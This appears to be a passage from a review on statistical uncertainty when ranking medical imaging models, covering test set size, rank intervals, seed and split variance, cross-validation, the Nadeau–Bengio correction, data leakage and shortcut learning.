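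Varoquaux and Cheplygina examined how much scores changed between test sets in eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle, a platform that scores each entry on a public test set during the contest and on a private one at the end. In five of the eight, the typical change between the two sets was larger than the gap between the winner and the model at the edge of the top 10%. They recommend at least several hundred test cases and ideally thousands. The calculation above suggests that several hundred are enough to detect leads of about 4 or 5 points, but not the 1-point leads typical of the MICCAI papers.

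### Rank intervals for more than two models

When a paper ranks many models, luck has more chances to affect the order. Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues (2021), in *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results*, demonstrated this with two simulated contests. In the first, five algorithms had clearly different scores on 50 test cases. In the second, all the scores came from the same distribution, so no algorithm was better than another. Both contests produced the same ranking from first to fifth, so a table of ranks would not show that the order in the second was due to chance.

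A rank interval gives the range of places a model could plausibly hold. Wiesenfarth and colleagues calculate it with a bootstrap. They resample the test cases and rank all the algorithms again 1,000 times, then report the middle 95% of each algorithm's ranks.

Rank intervals can also come from paired tests. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, test every pair of models in both directions. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. Take five models, listed in order of accuracy, where A is significantly better than D, and A, B and C are each significantly better than E:

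| Model | Significantly better models | Significantly worse models | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | D, E | 1 to 3 |
| B | None | E | 1 to 4 |
| C | None | E | 1 to 4 |
| D | A | None | 2 to 5 |
| E | A, B, C | None | 4 to 5 |

A has the highest measured accuracy, but B or C could be the best model. A larger test set might show a difference between them, so their overlapping intervals don't show that the three are equally good.

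Comparing five models requires twenty one-sided tests, and at a limit of 5% each, at least one could easily give a false alarm. Neuhof and Benjamini use Holm's correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To cover all five models at once, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure. A researcher can instead correct only the tests that involve one model. This gives narrower intervals, but they are reliable only for a model named in advance, not for whichever model ranks first.

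Models that rank next to each other are hard to order reliably, even with a large test set. *PubTables-v2* (2025), a benchmark for extracting tables from documents, tested how often smaller samples reproduce the order of models on its full test set. With 63 test items, about 90% of all pairs were in the right order, but many of those pairs were easy comparisons between good and bad models. Only 67% of neighbouring pairs were in the right order, and fewer than 1% of the samples reproduced the complete ranking. It took 4,000 items to get 90% of neighbouring pairs right. For medical images, these numbers will depend on how much the models differ in performance.

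The choice of unit affects rank intervals as much as it affects a single accuracy. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 language models on 100 questions from each of 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, nearly every model had its own clear rank. When they treated the subjects as the units, which is appropriate for predicting performance on new subjects, many intervals overlapped. Similarly, treating images rather than patients as the units can make a medical ranking look too certain.

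With enough test cases, even a trivial lead becomes statistically significant. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore suggest setting an indifference margin, such as 2 points, and counting one model as better only if its lead is significantly larger than that margin. Varoquaux and Cheplygina support the same approach for medical imaging and call it superiority testing. It requires more test cases than an ordinary significance test, because the whole confidence interval for the lead must be above the margin, not just above zero.

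## How training samples, random seeds and data splits reorder models

A very large test set measures a trained model's accuracy almost exactly, but each training run of the same method produces a different model. One training sample of 300 X-rays may include several cases of an unusual pneumonia and another may include none, so only a network trained on the first sample learns to recognise it. Even on the same images, two runs with different seeds can fit those images equally well and still disagree about some new patients.

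Suppose that two methods both average 88% over many runs, and that a perfect test set measures every run exactly. Five runs of each might look like this:

| Run | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.1% | 87.2% | A |
| 2 | 86.4% | 88.5% | B |
| 3 | 88.9% | 87.9% | A |
| 4 | 87.0% | 89.6% | B |
| 5 | 88.6% | 86.8% | A |
| Mean | 88.0% | 88.0% | Tie |

A researcher who trained each method once would report that one of them led by 1.0 to 2.6 points. That lead would be real for those two trained models, but it would not help anyone choose which method to train again.

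The runs in the table have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If B were truly 1 point better on average, A would still score higher in 28% of comparisons based on one run each, 9% of comparisons between five-run averages, and 3% of comparisons between ten-run averages.

### How much the seed matters

The effect of the random seed differs greatly between medical studies. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network for detecting the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Its developers retrained it with five seeds and got test accuracies of 82.6, 83.3, 84.5, 89.5 and 89.5%. Their main results table shows one of the 89.5% runs, but they give the mean, 85.9%, as the performance to expect.

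The Alzheimer's classifier in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* is an extreme case, with accuracies from 29% to 53% over three seeds. The seed with the lowest accuracy had the highest balanced accuracy, but that was only 40% on a task where guessing gives 25%, so the model had barely learned it. *BrainFusionNet*, a brain tumour classifier, varied much less, scoring between 99.75% and 99.87% over five seeds. Its scores had little room to vary because it classified nearly every test image correctly. All five runs also used the same split, so they don't show how much the score would change with other patients.

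Small differences between training runs can reverse a close ranking. In *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026), three runs of DenseNet-169 averaged 89.9% accuracy on 656 retinal photographs, and three runs of EfficientNetV2-S averaged 89.3%. But the best EfficientNet run, at 90.1%, beat the worst DenseNet run, at 89.6%. The researchers also tested two new ways to combine their networks. They decided in advance to count a gain over simple voting only if it appeared with all three seeds and exceeded the variation between seeds, about 0.45 points. Neither method passed this test.

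Some researchers choose the seed that gives the best result. *Enhancing accessibility*, a study of diabetic retinopathy, reports accuracies from 85.89% to 87.41% across five seeds and uses the best seed for all later experiments. This creates the same selection effect as a hyperparameter search. If five runs differ only by chance, the best will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Fixing that seed lets others reproduce the result, but the result is probably still higher than the model would typically achieve.

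A single run cannot show this variation. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* acknowledges that all its figures come from one run with unrecorded seeds, and that retraining alone could explain its 0.02 lead in Dice, the measure of overlap with the correct outline. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Heavily Imbalanced Lesion Segmentation* found that the methods' results overlapped so much across five seeds that comparing a favoured method's best run with a baseline's worst could change the conclusion.

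### Seeds, data and tuning compared

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues compared the main sources of variation on five tasks: classifying and segmenting everyday photographs, two language tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to an immune molecule. For each source, they trained a model 200 times, varying only that source. To vary the data, they drew the training cases with replacement and tested on the cases left out.

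The choice of data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training examples had an effect of similar size. Repeating whole hyperparameter searches with everything else fixed caused, on average, about as much variance as the initial weights. Many researchers vary only the initial weights and therefore miss most of the uncertainty.

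Resampling the data changes both the training cases and the test cases. Bouthillier and colleagues found that the usual standard error of a test score was close to the variation they observed in the classification tasks, so most of that variation probably came from the test cases. In a comparison, much of this error cancels because both models are tested on the same cases. The effects of seeds and training samples don't cancel, so they matter more to a ranking than to one model's accuracy.

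None of the five tasks involved medical images, but in the later retinal study, test sampling also added more uncertainty than the choice of seed. With 656 test images and an accuracy of 90%, the standard error from test sampling is 1.2 percentage points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 to 0.7 points.

Averaging over many runs helps less if the runs share a split or a set of tuned hyperparameters, because their results are then correlated. If each run has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of *k* runs is

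σ²/*k* + ρσ²(*k* − 1)/*k*.

If runs have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the average of a hundred runs is about as uncertain as the average of two independent ones. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, the average was at best as informative as that of two fully independent runs, however many times they retrained. When they varied everything except the hyperparameter search, it was as informative as the average of between two and a hundred independent runs, depending on the task. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours with a new search for each run.

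They then used simulations to see how often researchers would draw the wrong conclusion. They call a difference meaningful if the first method wins on at least 75% of data splits, which corresponds to an average lead of about 1.1 points in the example at the start of this section. Comparing one run of each method, and requiring a lead as large as typical published improvements, gave about 10% false alarms and missed about 75% of meaningful differences. Their alternative, which trains both methods on many splits and checks whether the first wins often enough to meet the 75% threshold, gave about 5% false alarms and missed about 30% of meaningful differences.

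### Rankings that change with the amount of data

More training data usually improves all the methods in a comparison, but by different amounts. Suppose a small network's accuracy is 88 − 60/√*n* percent after training on *n* images, and a large network's is 94 − 160/√*n* percent.

| Training images | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.0% | 78.0% |
| 400 | 85.0% | 86.0% |
| 2,500 | 86.8% | 90.8% |

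The two learning curves cross at about 280 images. This is a problem for researchers who save computing time by ranking many architectures on a small subset of their data and then training only the best ones on all of it.

Sgarro, Mendikowski and colleagues (2026), in *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets*, tested this shortcut. They built 39 small CNNs, using every combination of one to three convolution layers with 16, 32 or 64 filters in each. The four datasets contained 3,032 mammograms, 5,856 children's chest X-rays, 3,064 brain tumour scans and 2,750 photographs of skin lesions. They held out a fixed 20% of each dataset for testing and used 10% for validation. They trained every network from random weights on 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100% of the training images, five times each, with a new training subset and a different seed each time. This came to 1,365 training runs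 per dataset, or 5,460 in total.

They compared the ranking at each fraction with the ranking from all the training data, using Spearman's rank correlation:

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)),

where *m* is the number of networks and *d* is how many places a network moves between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Sgarro and colleagues considered 0.75 good enough for choosing architectures. This is a lenient standard, since with 39 networks it allows a typical move of eight places.

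The correlation stayed below 0.75 on every dataset for all fractions of the data up to 80%. Many correlations were close to zero and some were negative, including −0.25 for skin lesions with 5% of the data and −0.13 for chest X-rays with 80%. Two unrelated rankings of 39 networks will often have correlations between −0.3 and 0.3, so the negative values don't show that the order reversed.

More data also didn't always raise accuracy. Sgarro and colleagues found that 28 of 39 networks for brain tumours were more than 2 points less accurate with all the data than with some smaller fraction of it. The same was true of 25 networks for chest X-rays, 7 for mammograms and 2 for skin lesions. The researchers concluded that ranking architectures on part of the data is not a reliable shortcut.

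### Why the 39 networks changed places

Crossing learning curves could explain these results, but so could noise in the full-data ranking. That ranking is based on five runs per network, and Sgarro and colleagues don't report how well another five runs would reproduce it. If the networks' true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and single runs vary around them with a standard deviation of σ, two repeats of the same full-data experiment would have an expected correlation of about

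τ² / (τ² + σ²/5).

If the standard deviation is 1 point between networks and 3 points between runs, this value is only 0.36. It reaches 0.75 only if the standard deviation between networks is at least 77% of that between runs. The 39 networks are variations on one simple design and may be almost equally good. If they are, even a second experiment with all the data would fail the test.

Noise also inflates the count of networks that got worse with more data, because the count is based on comparing the best of seven noisy averages with one of them. If runs vary by 3 points and the amount of data makes no difference, noise alone produces an expected drop of 1.8 points. This might explain some of the smaller drops, but not those of 20 or 30 points.

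The larger drops may come from failed training. On the brain tumour scans, 19 of the 39 networks had exactly the same drop in accuracy, 0.233, and all 19 did best with 60% of the data. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The test set should contain about 285 gliomas and 142 meningiomas among 613 scans, so a network would score 46.5% by labelling every scan as glioma and 23.2% by labelling every scan as meningioma, a difference of 0.233. The 19 networks may therefore have labelled every scan as glioma when trained on 60% of the data and as meningioma when trained on all of it. The confusion tables for those runs could confirm or rule out this inference. If it is correct, the brain tumour results are evidence of unstable training rather than of harm from extra data, and these 19 networks are tied in the full-data ranking.

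To isolate the effects of architecture and sample size, Sgarro and colleagues also trained every network with a learning rate of 0.001, a batch size of 16 and a dropout rate of 0.3. But one learning rate is unlikely to suit both a network with a single layer of 16 filters and one with three layers of 64, or both 5% and 100% of the data. Separate tuning could have produced a different and perhaps more stable ranking.

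The experiment is therefore good evidence against choosing architectures from a few runs on part of the data with fixed hyperparameters, but much weaker evidence that the best architecture really changes with the amount of data. Repeating the full-data runs with new seeds and tuned learning rates would help to show whether it does.

### Splits and cross-validation in small samples

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* argues that randomly splitting a small dataset leaves too few cases for both training and testing, although people wrongly see it as a strength of a study. With 200 patients, a 70/30 split leaves 140 for developing the model and 60 for testing it. Using ten datasets of numerical features taken from medical scans, *Comparative performances of machine learning algorithms in radiomics and impacting factors* found that the split explained 9% of the variation in performance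 and that no algorithm was consistently the best. An, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, repeatedly split brain tumour datasets of 167 and 258 patients and warned that a single random split can give unreliable results.

Cross-validation tests every case, so the result depends less on one lucky split. Many papers report the average over the folds plus or minus their standard deviation. As Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) explain in *Model validation in machine learning*, the standard deviation describes how the folds differ within one dataset, not how the result would change with new patients. The folds are not independent, so it is not a margin of error, although readers may take it as one. In ten-fold cross-validation, any two of the ten models share eight ninths of their training cases, and each test case helps to train the other nine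 models.

In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) simulated datasets on which a simple classifier was about 75% accurate, then compared the classifier's cross-validated accuracy on each dataset with its accuracy on 10,000 new cases. One form of cross-validation held out a single case at a time, and the other averaged over 50 random splits that each held out 20% of the cases. The table compares the margin of error calculated from the folds with the actual margin, beyond which 5% of results lie on each side.

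| Cases | One left out: calculated | One left out: actual | 50 splits: calculated | 50 splits: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±13.8 points | ±18.9 points | ±3.4 points | ±15.3 points |
| 100 | ±7.4 points | ±10.3 points | ±2.0 points | ±8.1 points |
| 300 | ±4.1 points | ±5.9 points | ±1.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.2 points | ±2.9 points | ±0.6 points | ±2.1 points |

The 50 random splits gave slightly more accurate estimates, but their calculated margins were about a quarter of the true ones. Each extra split makes the calculated margin smaller without adding any patients. Varoquaux suggests rough margins of 15 points for 30 cases, 10 for 100, 6 for 300 and 3 for 1,000. The median sample size in 642 brain-imaging studies was 89.

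Most of this error comes from having few test cases. Varoquaux repeated the simulation with a perfect classifier that needed no training, and the errors were about the same. Some of the error therefore cancels when two methods use the same folds, but with small samples a method can still win by chance. Varoquaux also altered the labels of a brain-imaging dataset so that no method should beat 50%, then tried almost 50 standard analysis pipelines. The scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all twelve scanning sessions, but one pipeline reached 71% with only four.

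When a sample is small, a CNN's measured performance can depend heavily on which people are in it. In *Fear-induced brain activations distinguish anxious and trauma-exposed brains*, Wen, Marin and colleagues (2021) scanned 304 adults while they learned to expect an electric shock and then learned that it had stopped. The CNN received 40 numbers per person, the activity of ten brain regions in four phases of the experiment. In five-fold cross-validation, it separated people with anxiety disorders from healthy controls with an AUROC of 0.84. Wen and colleagues then repeated the analysis on random subsets of participants. With 20 people, the average AUROC over 100 draws was about 0.6, but the highest was above 0.9.

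If a hundred laboratories each scanned 20 people and only the one with the best result published, readers would see an AUROC above 0.9 for a method that typically does little better than guessing at that sample size. The literature shows signs of such selection. Varoquaux and Cheplygina combined 478 studies of Alzheimer's diagnosis and found that larger studies tended to report lower accuracy. Larger studies may also include more varied patients, which could also explain the lower accuracy.

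Wen and colleagues report a full-sample AUROC of 0.84 ± 0.01 from 100 repeats of cross-validation. All the repeats used the same 92 anxious participants and 138 controls, so the ± 0.01 does not include sampling error, which is about 0.03 by a standard approximation.

### The Nadeau–Bengio correction

Researchers often compare two methods by training both on many splits and applying a *t*-test to the differences in accuracy. Let there be *J* splits, each with *n*₁ training cases and *n*₂ test cases, and let *S*² be the sample variance of the differences. The ordinary test takes the variance of their mean to be *S*²/*J*, which is right only if the differences are independent. If each has variance σ² and any two have a correlation of ρ, then

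variance of the mean = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*), and

expected value of *S*² = σ²(1 − ρ).

The correlation makes the mean more variable and also makes the differences look more alike, so the ordinary test underestimates the variance of the mean for two reasons. The ordinary test multiplies *S*² by 1/*J*, but dividing the first line by the second gives the correct multiplier, 1/*J* + ρ/(1 − ρ).

The difficulty is that ρ is unknown. Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, replaced it with *n*₂/(*n*₁ + *n*₂). This would be the right value if the result on each test case depended on how many training cases there were but not on which ones. The corrected statistic is then

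*t* = mean difference / √( (1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁) *S*² ),

which researchers compare with a *t* distribution with *J* − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose 50 paired differences have a mean of 2.5 points and a standard deviation of 4.0. The ordinary standard error is 4.0/√50 = 0.57 points, so *t* is 4.42 and the difference looks highly significant. If each split has nine training cases for every test case, the corrected standard error is 4.0 × √(1/50 + 1/9) = 1.45 points. *t* then falls to 1.73, with a p-value of 0.091, and the 95% interval for the mean difference runs from −0.4 to 5.4 points, which includes zero.

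Adding more splits can't eliminate this uncertainty. If *S* stayed the same, increasing the number of splits from 50 to 5,000 would reduce the corrected standard error only from 1.45 to 1.33 points, while the ordinary one would fall to 0.06. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) applied the correction to 20 rounds of ten-fold cross-validation and got standard errors about 4.8 times larger than the ordinary ones.

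Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction on samples of 300 cases from a letter-recognition dataset. When there was no true difference, the ordinary test on repeated splits reported a difference far more often than its nominal rate of 10%, while the corrected test's rate was close to 10% or slightly below. The correction is still an approximation, and *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) describes it as heuristic. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimate of the variance of *k*-fold cross-validation can be unbiased for every kind of data. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) found that, for one family of cross-validated tests, the correction was too cautious with few folds and too lenient with many.

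Varoquaux prefers to compare methods on several datasets because the errors on one small dataset are hard to estimate. Some improvements that Varoquaux and colleagues had published did not carry over to other datasets.

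## Why accuracy falls on new patients and at other hospitals

A model can score well with every seed and every split of a dataset and still do badly on new patients if some test patients are also in the training set, or if all the images come from one hospital. More training runs, more splits and better statistical tests can't reveal these flaws in the dataset, because they only show whether a model's lead is stable within it.

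### Recognising the patient instead of the disease

Leakage means that information from the test data reaches training or tuning. In medical imaging it often happens because a dataset contains several images of each patient. A brain MRI scan, for example, is a stack of slices, and neighbouring slices of one head look almost the same. If researchers randomly split the slices from all patients into training and test sets, a network can classify a test slice by matching it to a training slice of the same head.

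In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned diagnoses to 200 people, so that there was nothing to learn, and trained three CNNs to predict them. The networks scored 49 to 53%, about what guessing would score, when all of a person's slices were in either the training set or the test set, but 94 to 96% when the slices were split at random.

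The results were similar with real diagnoses. On scans of 200 people, half of them with Parkinson's disease, the networks were 47 to 48% accurate when no person's slices appeared in both the training and test sets, and 94 to 96% accurate when slices were split at random. A reader who saw only the higher scores would think the networks could detect Parkinson's disease, when they were no better than guessing.

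*Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage* (Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini, 2022) made the same kind of comparison on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which scans tissue in thin layers. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (Li and Oluwadare, 2026) made it on brain tumours, and its folds had the same number of images of each tumour type under both splits. The last column of the table gives the share of the model's errors that disappeared when the same patient could appear in both the training and test data.

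| Task | Network | Patients kept apart | Images split at random | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, 200 people | ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 99.0% | 97% |
| Alzheimer's, 34 people | ResNet-18 | 57.5% | 99.0% | 98% |
| Parkinson's, 200 people | ResNet-18 | 48.1% | 96.1% | 93% |
| Retinal disease, 45 people | LightOCT | 60.3% | 89.9% | 75% |
| Breast cancer, 45 people | LightOCT | 93.5% | 97.8% | 66% |
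| Brain tumour type, 233 people (balanced accuracy) | ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 70% |

Leakage inflated accuracy by 4 to 48 points, but in every row it removed about two thirds of the errors or more. Much of the difference in points comes from how many errors there were without leakage, so a leak that adds only 4 points is not necessarily small.

Small datasets are especially vulnerable to inflated accuracy when slices from the same person appear in both the training and test sets. When Yagis and colleagues cut the Alzheimer's dataset from 200 people to 34, one network's accuracy fell from 66.0% to 54.4% when each person's slices were kept in the same set, but rose from 94.2% to 99.2% when slices were split at random. The rise is probably because fewer people are easier to tell apart.

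Li and Oluwadare also ran a more controlled test on the brain tumour images. They kept the test slices fixed and added to the training set either other slices from the test patients or slices from different patients with the same type of tumour. The test patients' own slices raised ResNet50's balanced accuracy by 5.9 points in one fold but only 0.2 in another. DenseNet121 gained 4.5 and 1.9 points. Only the 5.9-point gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect seems real but uneven, and the experiment can't show whether the models recognised the patients themselves or similar scanner settings or tumour positions.

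### Duplicates, augmented copies and preprocessing

Some datasets contain the same image twice. Tampu and colleagues report that the ready-made training and test sets in version 2 of Kermany's retinal OCT scans, published alongside the Guangzhou X-rays, overlapped by 92%. Their network scored 91.1% on that split and 66.9% when they split the same images by patient. Version 3 removed the overlap, and the score on its ready-made split was 70.4%.

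Repeated photographs cause a similar problem in dermatology. The HAM10000 collection has 10,015 images of 7,470 skin lesions. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets* (Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh, 2024) reports that DermaMNIST, a popular low-resolution version of HAM10000, has images of 641 lesions in both its training and test sets. After the researchers moved all of these images into the training set, ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.5%.

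The correction enlarged the training set and changed which lesions were in the test set, so scores on the old and new versions aren't comparable, and we can't conclude from them that leakage had been lowering the score. On a separate test set of 1,511 images from a skin-lesion competition, ResNet-18 scored only 67.6%.

The most heavily audited example is a brain tumour dataset on Kaggle, which merges three older collections. Three groups looked for test images with a copy in the training set, and their answers differ widely:

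- Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, found copies of 29% of the 1,600 test images.
- Asare (2026), in *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, found copies of 36%.
- Duong, Maswita and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Quantum Layer Help?*, found copies of 79%, because they also searched for mirrored and rotated versions.

Duong and colleagues audited a release that its curator had described as free of duplicates. Automatic checks can also report duplicates that don't exist. Vangala and colleagues found that a common duplicate detector flagged 93% of the test X-rays in the Guangzhou collection, although a pixel-by-pixel comparison found no copies. The detector matched X-rays of different children because chest X-rays have such similar outlines.

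Augmentation causes leakage when researchers distort or rotate images before splitting them into training and test sets, because versions of one original can then end up in both. In the Kaggle dataset, the file names of 103 test images mark them as augmented, and Duong and colleagues linked 101 of these to training images.

Preprocessing can also leak information from the test set if researchers fit it on all the data. Tampu and colleagues give the example of normalising brightness with a mean and variance calculated from the whole dataset instead of the training set. They didn't measure the effect, which is probably small, since the calculation doesn't use the diagnoses. Selecting features on the full dataset is more dangerous, and Varoquaux and Cheplygina report that some brain-imaging studies of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) did this. Suppose a researcher takes 1,000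 measurements from each scan, and none is related to the disease. About 50 will still differ by chance between patients and healthy people at the 5% significance level. If the researcher picks those 50 using all the scans, they will seem to predict the disease in the test scans too.

Many papers don't give enough detail for a reader to rule out leakage. About 31% of the studies reviewed in *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* used slices or patches of scans, and few of those that fed them to a CNN reported splitting the data by person. Another review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, found that only 2 of 44 deep-learning studies met all three of its criteria for credible results. *Using a ResNet-18 Network to Detect Features of Alzheimer's Disease* describes an attempt to replicate a paper that reported accuracies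 of up to 99.99%. Splitting by slice gave a median accuracy of 84%, which was much closer to the published results than the accuracy from splitting by person.

### Why deleting duplicates can leave the score unchanged

To correct for the copied images, Vangala and colleagues deleted them from the test set and rescored nine architectures trained on the Kaggle dataset. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.9 points on average, and it changed by no more than 0.3 points for every architecture that scored above 90%. They concluded that the networks had not gained from memorising individual images, but warned that a stable score doesn't mean the benchmark is sound.

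The other audits suggest that the score held up because deleting near-identical copies leaves mirrored copies and other slices of the same patients in the test set. Duong and colleagues traced 917 of the 1,600 test images to a collection with patient numbers, and 915 of these shared a patient with the training set. By their count, only 87 test images had neither a copy nor a known patient in training. Deletion also changes the mix of images, so the remaining ones may be easier or harder for reasons unrelated to leakage.

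Duong and colleagues had made this mistake themselves in an earlier version of their study, when they compared accuracy on leaked and clean test images and estimated that leakage added less than half a point. They then retrained the same models with all linked images and patients kept together, and accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. The fall was concentrated in images that had previously had a copy or another slice of the same patient in training. On 750 images with no such link, accuracy changed by only 0.4 points on average. They withdrew the earlier estimate.

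Retraining is the better test because it uses the same test images both times. The result also agrees with that of Li and Oluwadare, who retrained four CNNs on one of the three merged collections and found differences of 3.2 to 4.6 points.

### Does leakage change which model wins?

Let *e* be a model's error rate on new patients and *r* the share of those errors that leakage hides. Then

measured error rate = *e*(1 − *r*).

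Suppose that model A misclassifies 20% of new patients and model B 24%. If leakage hides half of each model's errors, the measured rates are 10% and 12%. The order is still right, but A's lead has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 2. If leakage hides half of A's errors and 70% of B's, the measured rates are 10% and 7.2%, and B appears to be the better model. The ranking can therefore change when leakage hides a larger share of one model's errors than of the other's, as it might if one model memorises more.

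Duong and colleagues found that leakage inflated accuracy unequally when they tested whether a small simulated quantum circuit improves a classifier. With frozen ImageNet weights, the quantum version trailed an ordinary layer of the same width by 4.4 points when the same patients could appear in both the training and test sets, and by 6.0 points when they couldn't. This fits the formula if leakage hides about 27% of each model's errors. In a smaller network trained from scratch, leakage added 5.2 points to the quantum version and almost nothing to its ordinary counterpart, so *r* clearly differed between them. In both cases, leakage narrowed the gap but did not put the weaker model ahead.

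It is harder to establish that the way patients are split changes which model leads. In Li and Oluwadare's first experiment, DenseNet121 led when no patient was in both the training and test sets, and ResNet50 led when patients overlapped, but this reversal did not recur in three new splits or with two new training seeds. In Yagis and colleagues' results, the leader differed between the two kinds of split on four of five datasets with real diagnoses. On three of those four, the networks did little or no better than guessing once people were kept apart, so their order there means little. On the fourth, the lead was 1.4 points in a sample of 200 people.

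None of these studies measured how much each model memorises. The random-label experiment could measure this, since a model can score well in it only by recognising people, but the three CNNs scored within about 2 points of one another. Leakage plausibly favours models that memorise more, but the evidence so far shows unequal inflation and narrower gaps between models rather than a repeatable change in which model scores best.

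### Shortcuts

Keeping training and test patients separate doesn't help if something other than the disease distinguishes the sick from the healthy in every part of the dataset. *Unmasking biases and navigating pitfalls in the ophthalmic artificial intelligence lifecycle* defines shortcuts as features a model learns that have no clinical connection to the diagnosis, such as the hospital or the imaging equipment. Varoquaux and Cheplygina give two other examples. Some X-rays labelled with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the chest drain used to treat it, and some photographs of skin lesions include marks that a dermatologist drew beside the lesion.

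Suppose a hospital X-rays 90% of its pneumonia patients with a portable machine, but only 10% of its healthy patients. A model that diagnoses pneumonia whenever it detects the portable machine will be 90% accurate there. At a hospital that uses the portable machine for everyone, the same model will diagnose pneumonia in every patient.

Vangala and colleagues looked for shortcuts by training a simple classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. On the Kaggle brain tumour dataset, it distinguished scans with tumours from those without, at a balanced accuracy of 95.9%. ResNet-50, which used the images themselves, scored 96.7%. File properties were this predictive because the curator combined images from different sources. According to Asare, 391 of the 400 tumour-free test images came from a single collection, while most tumour images came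 from elsewhere.

In the same check on the Guangzhou pneumonia X-rays, file properties alone reached a balanced accuracy of 99.2% in cross-validation within the official training set, but 49.6% on the official test set, which is no better than guessing. The file properties that distinguish pneumonia from normal X-rays in the training set don't do so in the test set.

The file-property shortcut could have affected the two pneumonia studies described earlier. Roy Choudhury drew all the test images from the official training set, and Saboo and colleagues shuffled the whole collection, so most of their test images probably came from that set too. The networks received resized pixels, not file sizes, but features related to file size, such as sharpness or framing, may survive resizing. Neither study shows that its networks used these features, and neither test set could have been used to detect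 it if they did. The official test set is safer because the shortcut fails there.

It is also uncertain whether the brain tumour networks rely on shortcuts. Duong and colleagues covered the tumours in the test images with uniform grey. One classifier's accuracy in naming the tumour type fell only from 85.6% to 83.0%, and the classifiers labelled no more than about 2% of the images with covered tumours as tumour-free. So they mostly did not use the tumour's appearance. However, the grey patch still showed the tumour's position and size, which alone predicted its type with 61% accuracy.

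Asare found that blanking out everything outside the brain lowered the accuracy of six fine-tuned networks by at most 1.3 points. Blanking out the brain instead lowered it to between 26% and 40%, where guessing gives 25%. The useful cues were therefore inside the head. They may include real signs of disease in the tissue around the tumour, or the way a particular scanner's images look.

Duong and colleagues trained classifiers on tumours from one of the merged collections. The classifiers were 81 to 88% accurate on new patients from that collection but 36 to 39% accurate on tumours from another, where guessing gives 33%. Wrong labels may explain part of the fall, because the dataset's curator had already reported labelling problems in the second collection.

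Accuracy can fall at another hospital even if a model hasn't learned a shortcut, because accuracy also depends on the share of patients who have the disease. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the accuracy of Roy Choudhury's frozen ResNet50 would fall from 92.9% to about 87% in a clinic where only 10% of children had pneumonia. Sensitivity can also change, for instance if the new hospital sees milder cases.

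### Equal scores, different models

Training can produce many models that score equally well on data like the training data. Some may rely on signs of disease and others on image features that come from the scanner, and the training data does not favour either kind. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls this problem underspecification and tests for it by retraining the same network with different random seeds.

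One test compared ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Their AUROCs varied significantly more on 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the 3,712 photographs in the standard test set (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four types of camera used in training, but their reliability differed markedly for the new type.

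A second test compared ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. For one type, with 798 images, the extra variation was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), but for another it could easily have been. The researchers called these results exploratory.

Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained with different random seeds, had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on the standard ImageNet images, which are everyday photographs. The standard deviation was about 0.1 points on these images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of them. The copies that did best on the standard images were not reliably the best on distorted ones, so picking the seed with the highest test score might not have selected the most robust model.

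Vangala and colleagues' results show a similar pattern for brain tumours, though with only three seeds. EfficientNet-B0's balanced accuracy had a standard deviation across seeds of 0.3 points on the usual test set and 7.6 points on images from another collection. For Swin-T, a transformer, the figures were 0.4 and 7.2 points. The choice of seed can therefore determine a model's rank at another hospital even if it hardly matters at the original one.

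### Which rankings survive a change of hospital

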